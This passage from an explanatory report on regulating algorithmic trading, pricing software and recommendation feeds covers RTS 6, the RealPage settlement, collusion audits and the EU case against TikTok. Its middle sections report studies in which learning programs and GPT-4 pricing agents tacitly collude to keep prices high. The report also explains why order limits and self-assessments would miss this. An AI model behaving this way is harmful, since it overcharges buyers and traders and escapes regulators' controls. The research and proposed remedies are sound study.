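RTS 6 requires the trader and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens. It also requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so if Knight had used one after five minutes, it would still have owned whatever it had bought by then. A sudden withdrawal from the market can also hurt everyone else, as the market makers' pauses did in 2010. For this reason, the *Resilience of Trading Systems* chapter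 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm "without creating disorderly trading conditions".

Exchanges can act when a firm's own controls fail. The FCA Handbook's *Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires the exchanges it covers to have mechanisms for managing volatility and to be able to cancel trades if those mechanisms malfunction. After the 2010 crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and later extended it to more shares. American exchanges have since replaced these pauses with moving price bands, which block trades at prices outside them and halt trading in a share only if its price stays at the edge of its band.

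Market-wide halts existed in 2010, but the first threshold was a 10% fall, which the market did not reach on 6 May. The crash would have triggered a halt under the rules in force since 2013, because a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops share trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day.

### Limits that ignore the strategy

Like other operating limits, order caps and trading halts work whether the problem is a typing mistake, a forgotten piece of code or a neural network that nobody can interpret. Trading suits such limits unusually well because every order passes through a firm's computers as a few standard numbers, which the firm can check before the order affects anyone. If that check fails, the exchange can pause the market and sometimes cancel the trades.

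Someone still has to set the limit at the right level and connect it to the orders. Citigroup's London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion for each share in a basket, which it later cut to $250 million. Knight had limits that could not stop an order, even though the Market Access Rule had applied for about a year. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data, but it fixed that fault without reviewing its controls more broadly. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason for caution.

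Firms can also choose the wrong quantity to limit. A cap on the size of each order might have done nothing in 2010, because the program was selling gradually. A limit on price or pace would have been more useful, and Gensler asked whether brokers should have to apply one. ESMA says that traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order. A learning program might learn to split orders by itself, which is another reason to limit running totals.

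### What ESMA asks about AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 explains how national regulators should apply the existing rules to it. RTS 6 requires firms to assess and validate their algorithms, governance and compliance every year, and ESMA wants regulators to examine how firms take their use of AI into account in that self-assessment.

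Systems that keep learning make it harder to say when a firm must test again. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including the retraining of a machine-learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Its briefing sets no numerical threshold, so a firm that updates its model every night has to decide for itself how much accumulated change requires a new test.

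Some firms use AI only to produce a signal, such as a prediction that a share will rise, and a conventional program turns that signal into orders. ESMA expects these firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their order limits. A firm needs little insight into the model to do this, because it can work out what its trading program would do with the most extreme signal.

Explanation is a harder requirement. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable. Whether they are depends on how detailed the explanation must be, which ESMA does not specify.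 A firm can usually describe a model's objective, inputs and limits, but it may not know why the model bought a particular share at 10:14. An order limit works without such an explanation, but an investigator who suspects manipulation may need to know what a set of orders was meant to achieve.

A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains fully responsible for these duties and must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. The duties also apply when a trader approves each order, if a computer has chosen the price or size. The EU AI Act currently adds little because it does not class AI trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

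### Simulated traders that learn to hold back

Order limits catch programs that trade too much, too fast or too far from the market price, but they would miss programs that make extra money by trading too little. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, show in simulations how programs could do this.

Their market extends the economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model. In each round, a few speculators know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to that value, and a large group of other investors buys less as the price rises. A market maker sets the price, weighing pricing errors against the cost of holding the asset. Each speculator is a Q-learning program, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. It keeps a running estimate of what each order earns in each situation, usually places the order with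 the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The programs remember only the previous round's price and asset value. They cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

A simplified example shows what two speculators stand to gain. Suppose an asset is worth $110, its price starts at $100, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1.

| What the speculators do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit for each |
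|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

Both speculators do better if they hold back, but each then has a reason to cheat. Dou and colleagues found that the programs could keep holding back when there was little noise trading and prices were slow to reflect the asset's value. The programs learned a price-trigger strategy, in which each holds back while the price stays near the level that restraint would produce and trades aggressively after it strays too far. In the example, cheating gains a speculator about $1,560 once, and each later round of competition costs it about $1,390. Two such rounds are therefore enough to deter cheating if the speculator values future profits almost as much as present ones.

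This strategy works only if speculators can tell from the price whether someone has cheated. If noise traders often push the price up by a dollar or two, a price of $106.25 is no longer a sign of cheating. Dou and colleagues proved that rational speculators cannot sustain price-trigger collusion when there is too much noise, or when prices reflect value too efficiently.

The simulated programs still earned supracompetitive profits (more than independent competition would produce) under those conditions, because of a flaw in how they learn. Larger orders have more variable results. In the example, an unlucky $4 rise in the price costs a speculator about $13,300 on 3,333 shares but $10,000 on 2,500. After a bad loss, a program lowers its estimate of what the larger order earns and may stop placing it, in which case no later results correct the estimate. After a lucky gain, the program keeps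 placing the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. Over many rounds, all the programs drift towards smaller orders. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and describe the result as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

Less noise makes price-trigger collusion easier but weakens the other mechanism, the learning bias, so a regulator could not rely on either calmer or noisier markets to solve the problem.

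Dou and colleagues present their work as a qualitative proof of concept, not an estimate of what real investors lose. All the simulated speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes collusion easier, although Dou and colleagues say this is not strictly necessary. They argue that real firms would have reason to stay with similar basic algorithms, since a better one would start a race that wiped out everyone's profits. This argument is less convincing than the simulations, because a firm with a better algorithm could make a great deal of money before its rivals caught up.

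Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". Colluding means having a secret agreement, usually with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". The objection is largely right as a point about law, because the American ban on cartels requires an agreement, and prosecutors would struggle to find one between programs that never communicate. The law has the same gap when shops use pricing software.

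Economists often use "collusion" more loosely, for behaviour that keeps profits above the competitive level through the threat of punishment. Price-trigger strategies fit that meaning. Over-pruning fits it poorly, since no program is deterring another, and is better described as a shared mistake. But Brown's objection does not remove the harm. In both cases the simulated market becomes less liquid, its prices become less informative, and the speculators profit at other traders' expense. They also earn more than they would by competing in the same market, so within the model the harm goes beyond the normal workings of a market. It is not yet known whether real trading programs behave this way. Dou and colleagues note that Gensler, by then chair of the SEC, said high-frequency programs were already cooperating without human input, but his statement is weak evidence.

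If real programs learned to hold back, the controls that European and American regulators built after 2010 would probably not detect it. Orders would be smaller than under competition and the price would move less, so no limit or halt would be triggered. ESMA's request for an explanation might not help either, because a firm could truthfully report that its program maximises the firm's own profit and has found that cautious orders earn the most. To see the problem, a regulator would have to compare several firms' trading with what competition would have produced, which no firm can do in its self-assessment.

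## Pricing software: higher prices without an agreement

Trading programs have so far learned to hold back from competing only in simulations, but rival sellers already use shared software to set real prices. In the best-known American case, over apartment rents, prosecutors could cite contracts between the software company and the landlords. If programs learn by themselves to keep prices high, prosecutors may have no such contract to cite.

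### RealPage's rent recommendations

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. By its own estimate it controls at least 80% of the American market for such software. The Department of Justice and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025.

The complaint in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment and Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how the software worked. Landlords who used either of two RealPage products gave the company private records, updated every night, of what each tenant paid after discounts, how long each lease ran, and how many people had viewed or applied for an apartment. RealPage combined the records of competing landlords and used them to send each landlord daily recommendations. It told one landlord that competitors' data could reveal days when a $50 increase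 was possible instead of $10. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other".

Some features of the software pushed rents up. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' rents. It would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the complaint alleges that doing so took more time and effort than accepting it, and that RealPage encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically.

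The government claimed that landlords had agreed with RealPage to share sensitive information, that they had agreed to use software that aligned their prices, and that RealPage had used its data to monopolise the market for rent-setting software. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Prosecutors cited a landlord who had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. One landlord's experience is weak evidence, because rents also rise for reasons unrelated to software.

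### What the judgment restricts

RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case against the company was still active at that point. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains these main terms:

- When the software calculates a rent, it may not use private data from other owners' buildings, with narrow exceptions such as buildings that have less than two years of records.
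- When RealPage trains its models, it may use other owners' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- RealPage's three existing models may pick up differences between states but not between smaller areas. New models that learn from other owners' private data may not pick up any regional differences.
- A limit on daily rent changes must allow decreases as large as the increases, and the landlord chooses the percentage.
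- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the Department of Justice can extend that period by up to 18 months. The department can also inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department may end it after four.

The age limit on training data makes sense because most American leases last 12 months. A model trained on expired leases can still predict, for example, that tenants will rarely renew after a large rent increase, but it has no access to the current rents of nearby buildings.

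These terms restrict the software's inputs and features but not its objective, so it may still search for the rent that it predicts will earn a landlord the most. Restricting inputs and features makes the judgment easier to enforce, since a monitor can check which data a program uses without deciding what a fair rent would be. But RealPage could comply with every term while rents stayed above the competitive level. The judgment partly allows for this by letting the Department of Justice ask the court for further measures within five years if it decides that the existing ones have failed.

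RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. It said the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned". Renters who sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators did get money. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth almost $360 million, about four years after the first lawsuits.

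### The critics' case

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for competition, sent the Department of Justice a criticism of the settlement. Its main objection is that competitors can coordinate by following the same pricing rules, even if they share no data. Suppose RealPage recommended an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a city. A landlord who expected competitors to receive the same advice could safely raise rents by 10%. Rents would rise without anyone using private information, and RealPage would record that the landlord had rejected the recommendation.

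The judgment's ban on using competitors' data to calculate rents does not cover data that landlords enter themselves, and the institute worries about this exception too. A landlord who obtained competitors' figures could type them in. The institute says RealPage could also train its models on such data, but the judgment forbids that and also stops RealPage from passing one landlord's entries to another. The exception is therefore narrower than the institute suggests. It could still matter in a city with only a few large landlords who talk to each other, although sharing figures that way might itself break antitrust law.

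The institute's point about training data is stronger. RealPage may combine its old private data with current public data, such as advertised neighbourhood rents, and a capable model may be able to reconstruct much of the information RealPage has lost. If the restrictions do work, they could delay rent cuts, because a model with less information about local conditions might be slower to recommend them. The institute cites evidence that rents fell faster in weak markets where many landlords used pricing software.

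Another critic, Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" The law firm Taft advised landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the Department of Justice addressed eight submissions and stood by the settlement.

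The 20% example shows that the judgment permits a harmful recommendation, but it leaves out the landlord's incentive to undercut competitors. If every competitor raises rents by 10%, a landlord who raises them by only 5% will fill more apartments. Whether rents stay high depends on what prevents this. A contract could, and two states have recently changed how their laws treat contracts for shared software.

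### California and New York

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers common pricing algorithms, meaning methods that two or more firms use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. Using or distributing one is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price.

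Legislators dropped a proposed ban on algorithms that use competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025). Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* doubts that the law forbids much that was legal before, because violations still require conspiracy or coercion.

The law's procedural change may matter more. In federal court, a plaintiff who alleges a conspiracy generally must begin with facts that rule out independent action, which is difficult for a renter who has not seen the landlord's software or emails. California no longer requires this, so more cases should reach the stage where defendants must hand over documents.

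New York's law, passed in October 2025, covers only housing but is much stricter. It applies to software that collects rents or lease information from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations counts as colluding, so prosecutors need no evidence of a deal between landlords. The law also covers public data, which RealPage may still use under its federal settlement. New York could stop the arbitrary 20% increase if the software had processed several landlords' rents to produce it, whereas California would need to show a conspiracy or coercion.

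The California and New York laws both target pricing software that competitors share. According to Paul Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms*, AB 325 does not affect businesses that develop or use their own pricing tools. It would therefore normally not cover two petrol stations whose separate programs track each other's prices. New York's law would not cover them either, because it applies only to rental housing.

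Federal law has the same gap, since its ban on cartels applies only where there is an agreement. In the RealPage case, the government could rely on the contracts in which landlords agreed to share data and use the software. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that in many countries, prosecutors have to show overt communication to establish collusion, so firms that keep prices high without communicating do nothing illegal. A practical reason for this is that a shopkeeper who sees a rival's price and decides against a price war is behaving normally, and a court could hardly order the shopkeeper to ignore that price.

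### How two sellers can keep prices high

Economists often study this behaviour with a simple market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and there are 100 potential buyers in each period. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose the first seller is

s₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here 2 is the average value that buyers place on either product, and 0.25 measures how much their tastes differ. The final 1 represents the option to buy nothing. Economists call this logit demand. Under it, a lower price attracts many of the rival's customers but not all, because some people prefer the other product.

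A seller who considers only the current period does best at a price of 1 + 0.25/(1 − s₁). When both sellers follow this rule, they end up charging about 1.47, which is the competitive price in this market. A company that owned both sellers would lose nothing when customers moved from one to the other, so its best price would be 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s₁), or about 1.93. The table shows what each seller earns.

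| Prices | Customers | Profit in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 47 each | 22.3 each |
| Both charge 1.93 | 36 each | 33.8 each |
| One cuts to 1.60, the other stays at 1.93 | 68 and 18 | 40.7 and 17.1 |

At 1.93, each seller can gain about 7 by cutting its price to 1.60. If they competed only once, both would cut. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 in the next period, the best the first seller can do is match that price, and it earns 22.3 instead of 33.8. This loss of 11.5 exceeds the gain, so one period of retaliation is enough to deter a patient seller, much as the threat of renewed competition deterred the simulated speculators.

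Pricing software is a concern partly because it speeds up retaliation. If the rival took 10 periods to notice the price cut, the first seller would gain about 69 before the rival responded, and retaliation would have to last at least seven periods to cancel that gain. A program that checks competitors' prices every few minutes removes most of the benefit of cutting first.

### Programs that learned to do this

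In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested simple learning programs in this market. The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Dou and colleagues later used for simulated traders. As in that later study, the programs remembered only the previous period, had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through prices.

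The programs typically earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum, or about 30 to 33 per period in the table. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and over the next few periods both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The programs had learned this pattern of temporary retaliation, which the theory of collusion predicts.

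But the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change an hour, 100,000 periods would take more than 11 years, and real costs and competitors would change in that time. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program might behave differently against a real rival that had learned in another way.

Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing software can raise prices in real markets as well as in simulations. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied stations after the software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to competitors. Stations with no nearby competitor did not raise their margins after such a change. In areas with two stations, margins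 rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. The 2020 version of their paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put this increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after the second station's adoption.

Better pricing alone is a poor explanation for this pattern, because isolated stations should then have benefited too. The delay also fits programs that slowly learn to avoid undercutting. However, the economists had to infer who used the software and could not look inside it. A program that learned nothing and followed a fixed rule to match every price cut immediately could also discourage cuts.

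### Two prompts for a language model

Language models can set prices without long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2026), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set prices for both sellers in the same market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their design in detail and repeats part of it. Two separate copies of the model each set a price in every period. Each copy received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself. The copies were not given the demand formula and could communicate only through prices.

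Fish and her colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. In both, they asked the model to maximise the user's long-run profit and explore different strategies. In the first, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices under the first were much higher and sometimes exceeded even the joint-profit price.

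Models given the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars, which may explain the higher prices. To test whether this concern raised prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an earlier point, replaced a model's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again. The model then set higher prices than it had the first time. The results also held with newer models and when the two sellers used different models.

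Neither prompt mentions cooperation with competitors, retaliation or price-fixing, and a cautious manager could easily have written the first one. An investigator who obtained it would find an ordinary request to make money. The firm might not know that its prices were too high.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1, an inexpensive Chinese model, to test three ways of bringing the prices down. The model first reproduced the difference between the prompts, although the difference was smaller than with GPT-4. Under the first prompt, 76% of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% under the second.

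Garra then tested three interventions, running each seven times with each prompt. One added a warning to the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market. Another reduced the sellers' profits when they charged too much. The last added a third seller, which picked prices at random around 1.47. The table gives the average price over the last 50 periods and the number of runs that ended above the competitive price, which was 1.47 with two sellers and 1.38 with three.

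| Intervention | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (7 of 7 runs) | 1.40 (2 of 7) |
| Warning | 1.58 (6 of 7) | 1.45 (4 of 7) |
| Expected damages | 1.51 (3 of 7) | 1.43 (2 of 7) |
| Random third seller | 1.33 (0 of 7) | 1.29 (0 of 7) |

The warning lowered prices under the first prompt but left most runs above the competitive level. Under the second prompt, prices rose slightly, possibly by chance. The small differences in the table are weak evidence because there were so few runs.

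The second intervention draws on the economist Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of how a cartel sets prices when it might get caught. In the model, a fixed fine does not change the price that the cartel eventually settles on, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge reduce it. In the two-seller market, if each seller expects to pay a fixed 5 per period for colluding, 1.93 is still their best joint price, because they pay the same at any other collusive price. If they instead have a 20% chance of paying three times the overcharge, the multiple that successful plaintiffs can claim in American antitrust cases, their best joint price falls to about 1.78. At 1.93, each seller overcharges 36 customers by about 0.45, so its expected damages are 9.9, compared with 7.6 at 1.78. A higher chance of paying would lower the best joint price further.

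Garra applied this idea by deducting an amount from each period's profit. The deduction grew the further prices rose above the competitive level and the longer they stayed there. The models were given only their reduced profits, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had identified the cause. Prices under the first prompt still fell to within about 2.5% of the competitive level, at which point the deduction took less than 5% of the sellers' profits. The deduction worked by changing the measure that the models were optimising, which the RealPage judgment does not attempt to do.

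Real damages take much longer. Renters waited about four years for the RealPage settlements, and a program that learns from daily profits would not learn to link those payments to the rents it had set. The firm itself would have to estimate the likely damages and subtract them from the program's reward. Garra's simulated regulator could also calculate the competitive price exactly, because it had the sellers' costs and the demand formula. An actual regulator would have to estimate both costs and demand.

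The random seller had the largest effect, even though it did not systematically undercut the others. Its unpredictable prices may have disrupted the models' pattern of following each other's prices, but a third seller also takes customers from the other two, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A regulator cannot easily create a real competitor with its own petrol station or apartment building, but it can block mergers and remove obstacles to new businesses, which are old remedies that work whether people or programs set the prices.

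Garra calls the results exploratory. They come from one model in one simulated market, and Garra chose the strength of the damages by calibration. The results are better evidence about which kinds of intervention are worth testing further than about how large the effects would be.

### Auditing prices for regret

Another approach is to check whether a seller is pricing as a competing firm would. In 2024, Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed an audit based on regret, which measures how much more a seller could have earned by charging a different price. A competing seller sets the price that earns it the most given its rivals' prices, so its regret should be low. A cartel member passes up profitable price cuts, so its regret is high. In the two-seller market, a firm that charged 1.93 throughout could have earned about 7 more per period by charging 1.60. It would fail the audit,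 whereas a firm that charged 1.47 against a rival at the same price would pass.

The audit needs a demanding measure called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more profit in the same periods. A simpler test would compare the seller's total profit with what any single fixed price would have earned, but a colluding seller that knows something about demand can pass it.

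Suppose a hotel, pricing in step with its rival, earns 30 on a weekday night by charging $80 and 60 on a weekend night by charging $150. It could have earned 34 on the weekday at $70 and 66 on the weekend at $130. Charging $70 on both nights would have earned only 74 in total, because the weekend would have brought in 40. Charging $130 on both nights would have earned 66, because the hotel would have had no weekday guests. The hotel actually earned 90, more than either single price would have earned, so it has no regret under the simple test. Its regret under the calibrated test is 10, because it could have earned 4 more on the weekday and 6 more on the weekend.

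The 2024 audit required a seller's program to try every possible price at least occasionally, so that the auditor could estimate what each would have earned. Many honest sellers would fail for trivial reasons, such as always charging $2.99 and never $3.00. The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues removes this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the most profitable result consistent with the data. The seller passes if its regret is low even on that assumption.

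They also show that the simpler test has a more serious flaw than the hotel example suggests. Some common learning programs are designed to earn as much as the best fixed price would, and a clever rival can lead such a program to charge above the competitive level for long stretches. Both sellers profit, and both would pass the simpler test even though neither has special knowledge of demand.

An audit of this kind covers only what the seller did in a particular period, so nobody has to read the program's code, prove intent or find an agreement. A program that passes this year could still fail next year. Hartline and colleagues think the law could make failure illegal in itself, as it already does with explicit price-fixing. This would close the gap that California and New York have left, because the audit would apply equally to shared software and to a firm's own program.

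The audit's main weakness is that regret depends on the seller's costs, which the regulator may not know. In the two-seller market, a price of 1.93 is far too high for a firm whose costs are 1, but it would be the ordinary competitive price if each firm's costs were about 1.53. An auditor who accepted any cost between 1 and 1.6 would therefore have to pass both firms, while one who could establish that costs were at most 1.2 would fail them. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning programs. The audit detected the high prices when the auditor allowed only a narrow range around the true cost, but the programs passed when the range was far too wide.

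They recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in each market before applying the test. Electricity commissions already do this for a few utilities, which must disclose their accounts to justify their prices. Doing it for thousands of landlords or petrol stations would be much harder, and a firm that expected an audit would have a reason to overstate its costs.

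## Recommendation feeds: regulating what a system maximises

The RealPage judgment restricts the data that pricing software may use, but not the software's objective. The European Commission wants to go further with TikTok and change what its main feed maximises. In November 2026 it told the company that the feed should stop choosing videos by how long people watch them. The Commission has not made a final decision. American courts and states have mostly taken a different approach.

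### How a feed ranks

When someone opens a social media app, software first narrows millions of available posts to a few hundred or thousand candidates. A model then predicts how this particular person would respond to each one. The ranking program multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, for example:

score = a × (expected viewing time) + b × (chance of a like) + c × (chance of a share)

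Engagement ranking scores each post by multiplying the chance of each reaction by a weight and adding the results, then puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. The company's staff decide the weights. In the ranking code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. A 2% chance of a reply added 0.27 points to a post's score, slightly more than a 50% chance of a like. People reply to posts that annoy them as well as to posts they enjoy, so a weight like this can favour arguments even if nobody at the company wants them.

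Whatever the person does next becomes new training data, so the feed partly creates the evidence it learns from. Suppose a feed starts by covering 10 topics equally, including dieting. A user watches dieting videos for an average of 15 seconds each and videos on other topics for 10. In each new session, each topic's share of the feed equals its share of viewing time in the previous session.

| Session | Share of videos about dieting | Average viewing time per video |
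|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.5 seconds |
| 6 | 46% | 12.3 seconds |
| 11 | 87% | 14.3 seconds |

By the eleventh session, the feed shows little else. The user never asked for this and may have lingered because the videos were upsetting. Viewing time has risen by 36%, and a moderator who checked every video would find nothing to remove. Real feeds are more complicated, and most mix in some unfamiliar material to find out what else a person likes, but the same feedback occurs in them.

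Likes are ambiguous too. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that people may like or share a video because they think an issue deserves attention, or save it to criticise later. The algorithm treats all of these as requests for more videos like it.

### What users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well engagement matches people's own judgement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first posts in each person's personalised feed and the newest posts from the accounts that person followed. They then asked each person about posts from both sets.

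Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political choices, which left them feeling worse about their political opponents. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for users' preferences except on political posts, where it was a poor one.

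The researchers also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have favoured posts that users already agreed with. A regulator that used these stated preferences would be relying on a different but still imperfect proxy.

That study compared posts without changing anyone's feed for long. Field experiments do, and their results depend on what the researchers change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For 10 days, a browser extension that worked without X's cooperation used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them down the feed for some users and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts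 made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The effect is small, but the change to the feed was small too.

Switching the algorithm off altogether has done less. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation.

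In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. People who switched to the chronological feed did not shift in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

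These experiments are evidence that ranking affects what people see and can affect what they think. They are weaker evidence about TikTok, because they concern political attitudes on other platforms, while the Commission is worried about mental health.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act does not prescribe what feeds should optimise for. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has been in this group since April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), and must undergo independent audits. Four of the Act's articles matter most for ranking.

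| Article | Who it covers | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small companies | Explain the main ranking parameters in its terms, including which criteria matter most and why, and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including how the design of the recommender affects them |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
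| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |

Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed or a list of locally popular videos can satisfy Article 38. But the platform can keep the profiled feed as the default, and it has an incentive to make the alternative inconvenient. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop returning users to the profiled feed after they had opted out. Judging by the X experiment, even an easy choice may not undo the effects the profiled feed has already had.

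Article 27 has a similar limit, because a platform can truthfully explain that viewing time affects its recommendations without changing how the feed in the dieting example behaves. Articles 34 and 35 go further because they require a platform to consider the harm its ranking could do and take effective measures against it. They resemble the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum favour, in which the firm runs its own system for controlling risks. The regulator does not need to know the right ranking in advance, but it must be able to tell whether the firm's measures work.

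### The case against TikTok

The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it preliminarily found the app's addictive design in breach of EU law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also said that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls took parents time and skill to use. It suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

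TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the European Commission added a finding about the protection of minors and said that TikTok should stop recommending minors' own videos to other users through the For You feed.

The finding of 6 November 2026 concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the same feedback as the dieting example: the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission believes this "rabbit hole" can damage mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials said no EU regulator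 had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action elsewhere.

Investigators chose to examine videos that were legal and allowed under TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. With help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, they analysed about 20,000 videos, along with TikTok's internal documents and data. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". As in the pricing audit, the investigators judged the system mainly by its output.

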